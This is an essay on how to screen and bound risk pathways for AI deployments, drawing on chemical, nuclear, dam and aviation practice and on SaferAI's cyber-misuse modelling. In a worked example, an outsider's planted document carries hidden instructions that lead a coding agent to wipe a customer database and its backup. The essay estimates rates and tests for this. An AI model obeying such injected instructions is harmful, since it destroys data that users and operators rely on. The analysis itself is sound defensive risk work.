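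Aviation's method for complex software is harder to apply to AI. Engineers can't test every state of such software, so they follow a strict development process, with more rigour where a fault would do more harm. They write down what the software must do, check that these requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. The company can do this for its permission system, but nobody can do it for a language model, because developers train the model on data and never specify most of its behaviour.

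### How Dutch analysts choose chemical installations

A large chemical plant can have hundreds of tanks, reactors and pipes, most of which add little to the danger outside the site. The Dutch *Guideline for Quantitative Risk Assessment*, usually called the Purple Book, therefore gives a method for choosing which ones need a full risk analysis. The calculation does not use accident frequencies.

Analysts first divide the site into separate installations. Two installations count as separate if a leak in one wouldn't release significant amounts from the other, which in practice means staff can isolate them from each other very quickly. This rule for deciding what counts as one item is better than most because it depends on how the accident would unfold rather than how someone drew the diagram. It still leaves room for argument, and the guideline recommends that the operator discuss the division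 with the authorities.

The analysts then calculate an *indication number*, A, which measures how dangerous the contents are:

A = Q × O₁ × O₂ × O₃ / G

Q is the quantity in kilograms. G is a limit value that is lower for more dangerous substances. For toxic substances, G depends on the concentration that kills half of a group of rats within an hour and on whether the substance is a gas, liquid or solid. The three O factors adjust for conditions. O₁ is 1 for a process installation and 0.1 for storage. O₂ is 1 outdoors and 0.1 inside a suitable enclosure. O₃ ranges from 0.1 to 10, depending on how much of the substance would be in the air after a leak.

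Suppose a site stores 30,000 kg of chlorine in an outdoor tank. Chlorine is a toxic gas with a limit value of 300 kg, and it evaporates readily, so O₃ is 10. The indication number is

A = 30,000 × 0.1 × 1 × 10 / 300 = 100.

The analysts then account for distance by calculating a *selection number*, S. For toxic substances, S = A × (100/L)² at a point L metres away. At a point on the site boundary 500 metres from the tank, S is 100 × (100/500)², or 4. For flammable and explosive substances, the analysts cube the distance ratio instead of squaring it, because the danger from fires and explosions falls off faster with distance than the danger from a toxic cloud.

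An outdoor process unit on the same site holds only 600 kg of chlorine. Its indication number is 600 × 1 × 1 × 10 / 300, or 20, and its selection number at the same boundary point, 400 metres away, is 1.25. Analysts select an installation if its selection number at a boundary point is above 1 and also more than half the highest number there. The tank's number is 4, so the process unit would need more than 2 and isn't selected at this point. If the operator removed the tank, the unchanged process unit would have the highest number and would need a full analysis.

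The method therefore uses a relative threshold, with a fixed minimum to exclude trivial installations. It also selects any installation whose number exceeds 1 at the nearest homes, regardless of how other installations score. Without this exception, a moderately dangerous unit could be left out because a very dangerous tank scored much higher, despite the risk to the people most exposed to the unit. A similar exception would be sensible in any AI screening that uses a relative threshold, especially for harms to people who have no say in the deployment.

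The calculation is simple but involves a lot of judgment. An enclosure gets the full tenfold reduction if it cuts the release by a little more than a factor of five. Storage also gets a tenfold reduction, presumably because less can go wrong in a tank than in a reactor. If so, the calculation does take some account of how likely an accident is. Industry and government representatives agreed on many of the guideline's values after discussion. The Netherlands has since issued other instructions, including RIVM's *Handleiding Risicoberekeningen Bevi versie 3.2* (2009), so operators should check those before relying on the older figures.

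The *Guideline for Quantitative Risk Assessment* also warns that its method can wrongly omit some sources of danger, such as loading bays, pipes between units, and the toxic products of a fire or a runaway reaction. These are hard to identify from a list of what each tank normally holds, because the substances are moving or don't exist until something goes wrong. The authorities can therefore add installations that the formula misses. The operator does the calculations, but only the authorities decide what the full analysis must include.

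Training compute is the closest AI equivalent of Q. The EU already uses it as a trigger, and Koessler and colleagues recommend it as a first filter. Screening by compute alone is like screening a chemical site by the weight of its contents without checking whether it stores chlorine or water.

The company could do somewhat better with facts it already has, such as how many records the agent can change, whether anyone can reverse the change, and how many independent barriers could prevent it. But it has no equivalent of the toxicity tests behind G, so multiplying invented scores for these facts would give a number without much meaning. It would be safer to use the facts to rank pathways than to drop those that fall below a cutoff. The company should also expect the same gap as in the chemical method, because a register of the agent's normal permissions won't show the weekend when engineers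 give it a wider login to move the database.

### What analysts could leave out at Yucca Mountain

The US government planned to bury spent nuclear fuel under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The project has stalled, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules for it contain one of the clearest written tests for what a hazard assessment can leave out. Analysts had to list the *features, events and processes* that could affect the repository over thousands of years. A geological fault is a feature, an earthquake is an event and the slow corrosion of a container is a process.

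The analysts then left out anything with less than one chance in 100 million per year of occurring, which is about one chance in 10,000 over the first 10,000 years. They could also leave out something more likely if omitting it would not significantly change the results for those 10,000 years, such as the size and timing of the radiation dose to people living nearby. They had to give a technical reason for everything they included or excluded.

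In 1996 a panel of ten experts estimated that rising magma would cut through the repository about 1.5 times in 100 million years, just above the limit. The plausible range extended from well below the limit to several times above it. Because the screening decision was based on the mean estimate, the analysts had to model volcanic activity.

Geologists could attempt this estimate because the region's old volcanoes provide a record spanning millions of years, but people assessing AI deployments have no comparable record. If the only evidence is T years of operation without an accident, the usual 95% upper limit on the accident rate is 3/T per year, which reaches one in 100 million after 300 million years. Even a hundred thousand copies of the agent, running independently, would take 3,000 years to accumulate that much operation, and the developer will replace the model long before then. A fixed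 probability this low only makes sense for AI pathways that depend on a well-understood physical event.

The second test is more promising because the company can apply it to a rough model. If the total risk is 0.04 losses per year, leaving out a pathway that contributes 0.0002 would change the total by half a percent and hardly affect any decision. Leaving out the mistaken deletion would reduce the estimate to 0.03. The analyst still needs a decent estimate of each contribution and has to decide beforehand what counts as a significant change, because the rule doesn't supply a percentage. A company that wants to release its agent next week could easily persuade itself that a 10% change is insignificant.

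The test also covers timing. A pathway that barely changes the yearly total could still change what the company should do first if it moves the expected date of a loss from next year to next week, before the new offline backup is ready.

### How dam engineers sort failure modes

No two dams have the same foundations, soil or construction history, so general statistics about dams are of little use for judging a particular one. The US Bureau of Reclamation and the Army Corps of Engineers, which look after hundreds of dams, assemble a team for each dam that includes engineers, geologists and people who operate it. The team studies design drawings, construction photographs and monitoring records, and inspects the site.

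The team describes each *potential failure mode* from beginning to end. For a leak, a useful description would start with a high reservoir during a flood, describe water carrying soil out through a crack at a particular place, explain why no filter stops the soil and why nobody intervenes in time, and end with the breach. "The dam leaks" is too vague. Alongside each description, the team lists the facts that make the failure more likely and those that make it less likely. It then separates the failure modes that drive the dam's risk from those that don't. The first group goes on to a fuller analysis, often with event trees, and the team records its reasons for setting the others aside.

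The coding company could use this method almost unchanged, and its database administrator should take part for the same reason that the dam's operator does. For the mistaken deletion, the adverse facts would include a login that works on both test and live data, and engineers who ask the agent to clear out old records every week. The favourable facts would include a permission check that blocks nine in ten wrong commands. These lists are more useful than a bare rating of "medium" because a later reader can see which fact has changed since the team met.

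The company lacks the dam team's understanding of how failures progress. Engineers know a good deal about how water erodes soil, and they can study past dam failures that began with erosion. Nobody has a comparable explanation for why a language model misreads one instruction and not another, so an AI team's judgment is more reliable on the later steps of a pathway than on the first.

A category for undecided cases would help AI teams screen pathways. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees many privately owned American dams, has used one for failure modes that a team can't classify without more information. With only two categories, an AI team would be tempted to classify a poorly understood pathway as not driving the risk, because it has no evidence that the pathway matters. A third category lets the team say that it doesn't know and name the test or record that would settle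 the question. Getting that evidence needs an owner and a deadline, or the team can leave difficult pathways undecided indefinitely.

### Fixed requirements alongside probabilities

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, compared how five sectors combine *deterministic* rules, which a design must satisfy whatever the odds, with estimates of probability. All five use both, in different proportions:

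- Nuclear regulators require a plant to survive a set of specified accidents, and risk assessments then cover a much wider range.
- An airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off.
- Banks rely mostly on probabilities of loss, but regulators also make them show that they would survive fixed scenarios such as a severe recession.
- Cybersecurity teams often rank known flaws by severity, while insurers press for estimates of loss in money.
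- The US Navy certifies its submarines' protection against flooding on evidence that inspectors can verify, such as measurements and tests. It doesn't accept probability estimates for this purpose because nobody can verify them.

Submarine engineers do use probabilities for new technology that has no such record, such as lithium-ion batteries, even though these estimates are the least certain. They use the estimates to improve the design, but certification still depends on the evidence.

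Touzet and colleagues argue that AI needs the same mixture and currently lacks the deterministic half. Engineers can't draw up a stable list of accidents that a model must withstand. A model may also circumvent a rule, and nobody can safely stage a real loss of control as a test. Touzet and colleagues want more research into provably safe AI, and they think the probability of the most severe harms must be zero.

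That last demand goes beyond what the other sectors achieve. A fixed requirement guarantees that a design has a particular property, but not that no accident will happen. The aviation rule against single failures still allows a combination of failures to cause a catastrophe, if the combination is rare enough. A reactor that can survive the specified accidents may not survive a worse one.

This more modest kind of guarantee is already available for parts of many AI deployments. Engineers can evaluate the permission system and the backup store around a model separately, even though they can't evaluate the model this way. The company can require that no single login can destroy both the records and their backup. An engineer can test this in an afternoon, but needs to repeat the test with each new model.

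Such a requirement also protects the records from pathways that analysts wrongly dropped, because it doesn't depend on the screening being right. For pathways that bypass the last barrier, such as a leak of the records, the company still has to rely on its estimates.

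## Keeping the sum of dropped risks small

A screening threshold applies to one pathway at a time, so it doesn't limit the combined risk of the pathways that are dropped. Suppose a company has listed 36 deployment pathways and roughly estimated each one's share of the total risk. Six of them contribute 30, 18, 11, 7, 4 and 3%, or 73% together, and the other thirty contribute 0.9% each. With a threshold of 1%, the company studies the six and drops the thirty. The dropped pathways add up to 27% of the total risk, almost as much as the largest single pathway.

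In symbols, the discarded risk is

D = Σ cᵢ, summed over the dropped pathways,

where cᵢ is the contribution of pathway i. If analysts drop n pathways because each is below a threshold t, they know only that D is less than n × t. For thirty pathways and a threshold of 1%, D could be almost 30%. The limit gets weaker as the list gets longer, so a company that searches thoroughly and finds many small pathways can end up discarding more risk than a careless one. It therefore needs a second number, an allowance for D itself. The examples below use 5% of the total.

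The company can leave a pathway unstudied and still include that pathway's rough risk estimate in the total. This is good practice, because leaving out the estimates would make the reported total 27% too low. But the company still needs the allowance, since nobody will look for safeguards against the thirty unstudied pathways.

### Staying within an allowance of 5%

The company could divide the allowance equally among all the pathways, much as the regulators of Concorde did with their assumed 100 failure conditions. The threshold would then be 5% / 36, or about 0.14%. Even if every pathway were just below it, the sum would stay under 5%. But the company could not drop any pathways and would have to do all 36 studies, because even the smallest pathways, at 0.9%, are more than six times the threshold. The rule is strict because it reserves part of the allowance for pathways that the company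 would never drop, such as the one that contributes 30%. Dividing by only the thirty small pathways would still raise the threshold to just 0.17%. Equal division is still useful when separate teams screen different parts of a deployment, because no team has to wait for another's list of dropped pathways.

The company could instead rank the pathways by estimated risk and drop the smallest ones as long as their sum stays within 5%. It could drop five, which total 4.5%, and a sixth would bring the sum to 5.4%. No other selection within this limit drops more pathways. But analysts need an estimate for every pathway before dropping any, and here thirty are tied for smallest, so the ranking doesn't determine which five to drop. It makes sense to drop those with the most dependable estimates, since a poorly understood risk estimated at 0.9% could turn out to be 9%.

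Grouping the small pathways saves the most work. If the thirty fall into three families of ten, each family contributes 9% and the company keeps all three. It then needs nine studies and drops no pathways. This works only if the pathways in a family share something that one study can examine, such as a permission check. Otherwise, each pathway still needs its own study.

| Rule | Studies needed | Discarded risk |
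|---|---|---|
| 1% threshold alone | 6 | 27% |
| 5% divided among 36 pathways | 36 | 0% |
| Drop the smallest, up to 5% in all | 31 | 4.5% |
| Group the small pathways into three families | 9 | 0% |

A company should usually group pathways first and then drop the smallest remaining risks. How it defines a single pathway affects every row of the table, which is another reason to fix the grouping rules before estimating anything.

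### Why contributions add even when pathways share causes

Expected harms add up whether or not the pathways are independent. Suppose two pathways each have a 10% chance per year of causing a $1 million loss, so each has an expected harm of $100,000 a year. If they are independent, both losses occur in 1% of years and exactly one occurs in 18%, so the expected total is 0.01 × $2 million + 0.18 × $1 million, or $200,000 a year. If a single cause always triggers both, the losses occur together in 10% of years and never separately, so the expected total is 0.10 × $2 million, or $200,000 a year.

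Dependence changes how the losses are spread. In the example, the chance of any loss in a year falls from 19% to 10%, while the chance of losing $2 million rises from 1% to 10%. A company that could survive losing $1 million but not $2 million is therefore ten times as likely to fail. Analysts should check that the combined loss has its own entry on the list before they drop several pathways that one event could set off.

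Errors in the estimates can share a cause too. Suppose each of the thirty small estimates has a standard deviation as large as the estimate itself, 0.9% of the total. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the sum has a standard deviation of 0.9% × √30, or about 4.9%. If all thirty estimates depend on the same guess about how often the model misreads instructions, the errors don't cancel, and the standard deviation is 27%. The best estimate of the discarded risk is 27% either way, but in the second case the actual risk could easily be twice as high.

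Adding risks also requires that two losses together do as much harm as the sum of the harm each would do separately. Deleting a database that is already gone does no further harm, while losing both the database and the activity log does more harm than that sum.

Simple addition can also count an overlap twice. In *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project*, a draft volume on fires, earthquakes and high winds, Ball explains how this inflated the project's own results. In Ball's example, events A, B and C each have a probability of one half. An accident happens if A or B occurs, and C determines which of two kinds it is. The probability of an accident is 0.75, so each kind should get 0.375. The software gives "A without C" and "B without C" a probability of 0.25 each and combines them as if they were independent, even though both require that C doesn't happen. It gets 0.4375, which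 is 17% too high.

The error is small enough to ignore when failures are rare, but it was large for strong earthquakes, where many things are likely to fail at once. AI pathways often contain likely steps too, such as a persistent user eventually getting past a filter. An inflated total can make the screening less safe, because it makes every other pathway's share look smaller and so easier to drop.

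### How nuclear analysts limit what they leave out

American nuclear analysts conventionally call an accident sequence *significant* if it is one of the largest sequences that together make up 95% of the core damage frequency, or if it contributes more than about 1% by itself. Only the six large pathways of the 36 meet the 1% criterion. The 95% criterion adds 25 of the small ones, because 73% + 25 × 0.9% is 95.5%. The remaining five carry 4.5% of the risk, the same result as when the company drops the smallest pathways first.

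The 1% criterion matters when a few sequences dominate. If one sequence makes up 96% of the risk and another 2%, the first alone reaches the 95% threshold, but the second still counts as significant because it exceeds 1%.

Analysts apply this definition after calculating the sequences, to decide which results deserve the most care, so it isn't strictly a screening rule. The ASME/ANS standard used to describe three grades of analysis. The 2022 edition removed the most demanding grade because the one below it already required refined and realistic analysis of whatever matters most to the risk. An AI company could likewise concentrate its effort on the significant pathways, provided it has at least rough estimates for the rest.

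#### Lowering the cut-off until the total stops moving

A plant model can generate an enormous number of failure combinations, and the software discards those below a cut-off frequency, a step analysts call *truncation*. The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020) requires a cut-off that removes no significant sequences and is low enough that the core damage frequency stays stable when analysts lower the cut-off further.

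This gives a direct test for discarded risk. If the company with 36 pathways lowers its cut-off from 1% to 0.5%, the sum of the risks it keeps rises from 73% to 100%, which shows that 1% was too high. But the test can fail if the step is too small. An analyst who lowered the cut-off from 2% to 1% would see the same six pathways and the same 73%, conclude that the total was stable, and miss the thirty small pathways just below 1%. Lowering the cut-off by a factor of ten each time makes this mistake less likely.

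The NRC's Level 3 project used a cut-off of 10⁻¹² per year of reactor operation. Its simplified fire model kept the sequences that made up 99.9% of the core damage frequency from fire, so it discarded 0.1%, a fiftieth of the allowance in the example. A computer can examine millions of tiny combinations quickly, but people have to write and judge each AI pathway, so a company will probably have to discard a larger share. It can still roughly estimate that share.

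The project also shows that a category of risk can disappear while the total stays stable. Earlier versions of the model included a small frequency for high winds causing a release in which the containment fails to seal but water traps some of the radioactivity. The cut-off removed this category entirely but hardly affected the total. A kind of harm could vanish from an AI assessment in the same way, so analysts should check that every kind of harm on their original list still has at least one pathway.

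Another omission arose because the software discarded combinations of events before analysts adjusted the probabilities for links between human errors. People who make one mistake under stress are more likely to make another. Suppose an initiating event happens 10⁻⁵ times a year and each of two human errors has a probability of 10⁻⁴. If the errors are treated as independent, the combination has a frequency of 10⁻¹³ a year, which is below the cut-off. But if the first error raises the probability of the second to 0.5, the true frequency is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 500 times the cut-off. Ball acknowledges that this could make the results too low. A test on internal events and floods found a minimal effect, and the project assumed the same for fires, earthquakes and winds. That is plausible, but an earthquake strains operators in ways that an ordinary equipment failure doesn't. Analysts assessing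 AI deployments can avoid the problem by accounting for shared causes before they drop anything.

Truncation can also distort the apparent value of a safeguard. Engineers use *importance measures* to calculate how much the risk would change if a component always worked or always failed. Čepin's *Method for Setting up the Truncation Limit of Probabilistic Safety Assessment* found that these measures can have large relative errors, and that a stricter cut-off requirement can reduce those errors by more than a factor of ten. Suppose the company's activity log protects only against the thirty small pathways. Once analysts drop those pathways, the log appears to protect against nothing, and a manager looking for savings may switch it off. The company should therefore check the full list before it removes a safeguard.

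### When a study is worth its cost

Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff once described reactor safety issues as all potentially significant, with only a few truly so, and ranked more than 200 of them by priority. A company can make a similar ranking by refining the earlier test, which weighed the likely loss against the cost of a study but assumed that the company would fix whatever the study found. Without that assumption, a study is worth doing if

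c × r × T > C.

Here c is the pathway's expected harm per year, r is the fraction of that harm the company would remove because of the study, T is the number of years before the result becomes outdated, and C is again the cost of the study.

Suppose the 36 pathways have a total expected harm of $10 million a year, each study costs $20,000, r is one half and T is one year. A pathway that contributes 0.9% of the total has an expected harm of $90,000 a year, so studying it prevents about $45,000 of harm, more than twice what the study costs. If the company dropped all thirty such pathways, it would save $600,000 but forgo $1.35 million in prevented harm.

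At a company whose total expected harm is $1 million a year, the same study prevents only $4,500 of harm and isn't worth its $20,000 cost. If this company dropped only the five smallest pathways to stay within its 5% allowance, it would spend $500,000 studying the other 25 small pathways to prevent about $112,500 of harm. Grouping pathways into families also helps here. A family of ten has an expected harm of $90,000 a year, so a $30,000 joint study that removes half of this harm is worth doing, although none of the ten separate studies would be.

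The company can't decide how much to spend on assessment from a share of the total risk alone, because 1% of a small risk may not justify a week's work. Calculating the amount requires the same rough estimates as the screening, and it has to include harm to customers and the public, because the company will study too little if it counts only its own losses.

When a company can't study everything above its allowance, it shouldn't quietly raise the allowance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide says analysts should assess every contributor they can't show to be insignificant to the decision. Many risk models are incomplete, so the guide also lists ways to make up for the gaps. Plant owners can add compensating measures, restrict a planned change to the parts of the plant that the model covers, or use a bounding analysis to show that the missing risk is probably below a certain value.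 Similarly, an AI company could keep its coding agent away from the billing system until someone has studied the pathways that involve that system. The commission treats screening as a source of uncertainty that decision-makers have to take into account, so whoever approves the deployment should see the discarded risk next to the total.

### Rare and extreme harms

Ranking by expected harm can put the most severe pathways at the bottom of the list. Suppose the company whose expected harm totals $10 million a year has one more pathway, which would cause $100 billion in damage and has an estimated frequency of one in ten million per year. Its expected harm is $10,000 a year, or 0.1% of the total, so the company would drop it first under any rule in the table except grouping, and dropping it would use hardly any of the allowance.

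The estimate is likely to be bad. If the company underestimated the frequency of a common accident by a factor of a thousand, it would soon see the error in its records. But if it made the same error about the $100 billion pathway, it would have no evidence of the error until the disaster, and the true expected harm would be $10 million a year, as much as all the other pathways together. A low average is also little comfort to people who can't recover from the event. A company worth $2 billion can't lose more than that, so if it counts only its own losses, it will understate this pathway's harm by a factor of 50.

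A company should therefore have a *severity override*, a rule that keeps any pathway leading to harm above a stated threshold, whatever its share of the total risk. The company could take this threshold from California's definition of catastrophic risk. Like aviation's ban on single failures that cause a catastrophe, the override applies however small the estimated probability is. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that when consequences are very high, prudence requires very low probabilities. This argument is about which risks to accept, but it also supports the override, because nobody can be confident that a probability is very low without studying it.

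Some nuclear analysts achieve a similar effect by ranking severe outcomes separately. In the Level 3 project's fire results, only 0.06% of total release frequency comes from accidents in which a steam generator tube breaks and radioactive material has a direct way out of the plant. The project still classifies these accidents as significant because it judges categories by their contribution to large releases. They account for roughly 4% of large early releases, which are only about 1.5% of the total. An AI company could similarly calculate each pathway's share of recoverable losses, permanent losses and deaths separately. This would show which pathways contribute most to each kind of harm, but the company would still need an override, because a pathway can be a small part of the worst category and still be badly estimated.

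The definition of a pathway lets analysts ask for evidence that each stated step is possible. This gives some protection against the override keeping everything, since with enough imagination almost any pathway ends in catastrophe. For example, an email assistant might offend a diplomat and start a war. Analysts can also still drop an extreme pathway for a plain reason, such as the agent having no access to the system it would need, if someone has tested this thoroughly. Under the override, they can't drop it merely because the estimated number is small. The study can be short if every version of the pathway passes through one barrier, because analysts can then concentrate on that barrier.

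### Who should set the allowance

The company that pays for the studies and wants to release the product has an interest in a generous allowance. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) make a broader argument about AI risk thresholds, mainly for military and other safety-critical uses. They argue that governments and the public have not agreed on how much risk from AI is tolerable, and that developers have set their own standards, which suit fast adoption. Developers promise in their frameworks, for instance, that a model won't cause a large-scale catastrophe, but they don't give a number or a clear definition. Khlaaf and West want bodies that include civil society, legislatures and the judiciary to set the tolerances instead.

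Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. He also pointed out that measuring involves values. Some people consider one person disabled for a year worse than 365 people disabled for a day each, but a sum of expected harms treats the two as equal because the total number of days is the same. The measured size of the discarded risk therefore depends on a value judgment even before anyone chooses what percentage of the total risk to discard.

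The best reply is that an allowance for discarded risk sets how complete the analysis must be, not how much harm is tolerable, and the people who do the analysis are well placed to judge its completeness. Khlaaf and West concede that agreeing on tolerances can take years or decades. But companies are screening pathways now, and a published allowance of 5% is easier to criticise than an unwritten one.

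This reply is right about the urgency but only partly right about the allowance. When a pathway goes unstudied, nobody decides whether its risk is acceptable, and in practice the people exposed to it have to tolerate it. The two kinds of threshold are also connected. Suppose a company may deploy its agent only if the total risk is at most 0.05 losses per year, and the pathways it has studied add up to 0.04. The unstudied pathways must then add less than 0.01, so their estimated total must stay below 0.005 if the estimates could be too low by a factor of two. If the studied pathways add up to 0.049, the limit on that estimated total falls to 0.0005. An allowance derived this way is better founded than a round 5%, and it mostly depends on whoever sets the acceptance threshold. The severity override is even less of a technical matter, because it specifies which harms are too serious to leave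 to a rough estimate.

The nuclear industry takes part in these decisions. The committee responsible for the ASME/ANS standard had chairs and vice-chairs from organisations that build or run reactors. But no single plant owner could choose the rules for its own assessment. The committee's procedures required a balance of interests and a public comment period, and the NRC endorsed earlier editions of the standard only with its own exceptions and clarifications.

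AI companies could adopt part of this arrangement before any public body acts. A company could publish its allowance and severity limit before estimating anything, and let an outside reviewer make them stricter but not looser. The NRC guide's rules for reviewers would suit this role. Reviewers need experience doing the kind of work they check, and may not review anything that they or their direct supervisors worked on or supervised.

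## Estimating a pathway's contribution with conservative bounds

Analysts need a number for each pathway to compare with a threshold or add to the discarded risk, but the number doesn't have to be accurate. If the threshold is 0.004 losses per year, it hardly matters for screening whether a pathway contributes 0.001 or 0.00001. A bounding estimate is often enough, because an analyst can stop after showing that the contribution is very probably below 0.004. If the bound is above the threshold, the pathway may be serious or the analyst may have been very cautious, so the pathway stays on the list until someone finds out which.

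### Multiplying the steps

Most estimates of a misuse pathway take the form of a product:

contribution = attempts per year × probability that every later step succeeds × harm per success

For an accident, the attempts are triggers, such as wrong commands. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits attempts into the number of people who try and the number of times each one tries, because AI could increase either number.

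The example below uses the hidden-instructions pathway at the company with the coding agent, in which an outsider's document contains a hidden instruction for the agent to wipe the customer database. All the inputs are invented.

| Input | Best guess | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Planted documents the agent reads per year | 2 | 10 |
| Agent obeys | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 |
| Permission check lets the command through | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 |
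| No usable backup survives | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| **Losses per year** | **0.002** | **0.2** |
| Cost of a loss | $5 million | $8 million |
| **Expected harm per year** | **$10,000** | **$1.6 million** |

The probability that the backup fails is much higher than the one in twenty used for the mistaken deletion, because an attacker can tell the agent to delete the backup as well, and the agent's login reaches the backup store. The analyst has to estimate each probability assuming that the earlier steps happened for the reason given in this pathway. Copying the figure from the accident would make the best guess ten times too low.

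With a threshold of 0.004, or 10% of the company's total risk, the company could drop the pathway based on its best guess. But the bound is fifty times the threshold, so the company has to keep the pathway for now. It can then tighten whichever inputs are easiest to improve. If it gives the backup store a separate login, the chance that no backup survives might be at most one in twenty, which lowers the bound to 0.01. Testers could then plant 300 documents. If the agent obeys none of them, the usual 95% upper limit on the rate is 3/300, or 1%. The bound then falls to 10 × 1/100 × 1/5 × 1/20 = 0.001, which is below the threshold, so the company can set the pathway aside.

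The test covers only documents like the ones the testers wrote. An attacker can throw away the versions that fail and reuse the one that works, so the testers need time to adapt their documents too.

If nobody can estimate the probability of a step, an analyst can set it to 1. With the separate login in place, assuming that the agent always obeys gives 10 × 1 × 1/5 × 1/20 = 0.1, which is too high to drop the pathway. If the other barriers were stronger, the same assumption could give a result below the threshold, and the company wouldn't need to predict the model's behaviour.

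Analysts can also make a risk look small by describing it in more steps. Ten steps that each succeed 80% of the time give a combined probability of about 11%. But an attacker who is skilled enough for the first step may nearly always manage the other nine, in which case the true probability is close to 80%. Murray and colleagues follow two rules worth copying. They include only steps whose failure would stop the attack, and they ask for the probability of each step given success at the one before.

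### How cautious a chain of bounds is

Multiplying several cautious figures gives a result that is more cautious than any of them. Suppose an analyst sets each of four inputs at its 95th percentile, so that each has a one in twenty chance of being too low. If the inputs are independent, lognormal and equally uncertain, the true product exceeds the calculated one only about once in 2,000 cases. On a logarithmic scale, each input is set 1.645 standard deviations above its median, so the sum is 4 × 1.645 = 6.58 of those standard deviations above its own median. Because independent errors partly cancel, the standard deviation of the sum is only √4 = 2 times that of one input, which puts the result 6.58 / 2 = 3.29 standard deviations above the median.

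This much caution will keep some trivial pathways on the list. But if one mistake made all four inputs too low, the errors would not cancel and the product would only be a 95th percentile. AI estimates often have this weakness because a single judgment about the model's capability affects several steps. It makes sense to keep the extra caution in the first pass and do a more careful calculation only for pathways that narrowly fail.

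An expert's "highest plausible value" is usually less conservative than it sounds. Suppose an expert is 70% confident that the agent obeys planted instructions between 1% and 10% of the time. If the uncertainty is lognormal, there is a 15% chance that the true rate is above 10%, and the 95th percentile is about 20%. An analyst who entered 10% as the bound would understate that input by about a factor of two. Analysts should therefore ask experts how confident they are in the range, and widen it accordingly.

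### Why a wide range raises the mean

Screening by share uses means, and as with the pipe break at a reactor, a mean can be much higher than the median. How much higher depends on the width of the range. Suppose a pathway has a median frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year and a 95th percentile ten times higher. If the estimate is lognormal, the standard deviation of its logarithm is

σ = ln 10 / 1.645 ≈ 1.40

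and the mean is

5 × 10⁻⁷ × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁶.

The pathway passes a threshold of 10⁻⁶ by its median and fails by its mean. The gap grows quickly as the estimate becomes less certain:

| 95th percentile, as a multiple of the median | Mean, as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 50 |
| 300 | 410 |

In the last row, the mean is higher than the 95th percentile. This happens whenever the 95th percentile is more than about 220 times the median, because a few extreme values then account for most of the average. Using the 95th percentile as a bound would then be less cautious than using the mean, which is the opposite of what people expect.

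A mean like that depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve far beyond any evidence, so it isn't reliable either. A hard limit works better if there is one. For example, the company can't lose its only database to hidden instructions more often than the agent reads outside documents, so a weekly limit on those documents would cap the frequency whatever the model does. Without such a limit, a pathway with such a wide range should stay on the list.

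### A method tried on cyberattacks

The research organisation SaferAI has made one of the first serious attempts to quantify the risks of AI misuse. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies SaferAI's six-step method to nine kinds of attack.

1. *Choose the scenarios.* The team combined types of attacker, target and attack. The categories suggested in the methodology paper allow 560 combinations, and the team settled on nine scenarios. It favoured attacks that have been common, removed unrealistic ones and near-duplicates, and required that AI would probably help.
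2. *Break each scenario down* into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the steps of the attack and the damage. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK.
3. *Estimate the risk without AI*, from past incidents and industry surveys.
4. *Choose indicators of AI capability.* The team used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that earned their finders a reward.
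5. *Ask experts how AI would change each number.* A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to complete a certain step if its AI could solve every benchmark task up to a given difficulty.
6. *Combine the answers by simulation.* A computer draws a value for each input from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times with experts picked at random. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

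The first step screens attacks without using numbers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their choice favours familiar attacks, but argue that new ones probably make up little of the risk over the next twelve months. That may be right for theft and extortion, but favouring familiar attacks is a poor rule for rare disasters, which it would tend to miss because they have no history.

One scenario concerns ransomware. Groups of about ten professional criminals break into small businesses, steal their data, encrypt what is left and demand payment. Without AI, the calculation is

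10 groups × 200 attacks a year × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The 0.064 is the chance that an attack gets through every technical step, such as collecting the victim's data (90%) and encrypting it (80%). The $0.8 million is mostly the cost of recovery, because only about 30% of victims pay.

The team then checked the result against outside figures. Each group would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs, which is plausible for skilled criminals. The ten groups have 100 members out of perhaps 3,000 people in the trade. If everyone earned about the same, worldwide ransoms would be around $600 million, compared with a reported $813 million for 2024. Any company can do a similar check with little effort. If its listed pathways imply fifty lost databases a year across an industry that reports two, some of the inputs must be wrong.

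With AI, the estimates for yearly damage in this scenario were:

| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| AI that solves every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million and the $102 million without AI aren't comparable, because one is the most likely value in a simulation and the other is a product of single best guesses. Their closeness therefore doesn't show that AI made no difference. A lognormal curve through the two outer values in the first row would have a mean of roughly $450 million, more than four times the most likely value. A company with a $200 million threshold would keep this scenario if it used the mean and drop it if it used the most likely value.

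#### Human and simulated experts

The estimates in the table came from five simulated experts, each played by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Murray and colleagues also used human experts for the ransomware scenario, but not for the other eight. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed. Each had to supply about fifty best guesses with ranges and reasons, discuss them with the others, and then revise them. According to the methodology paper, the work for one scenario can take up to a month, part-time.

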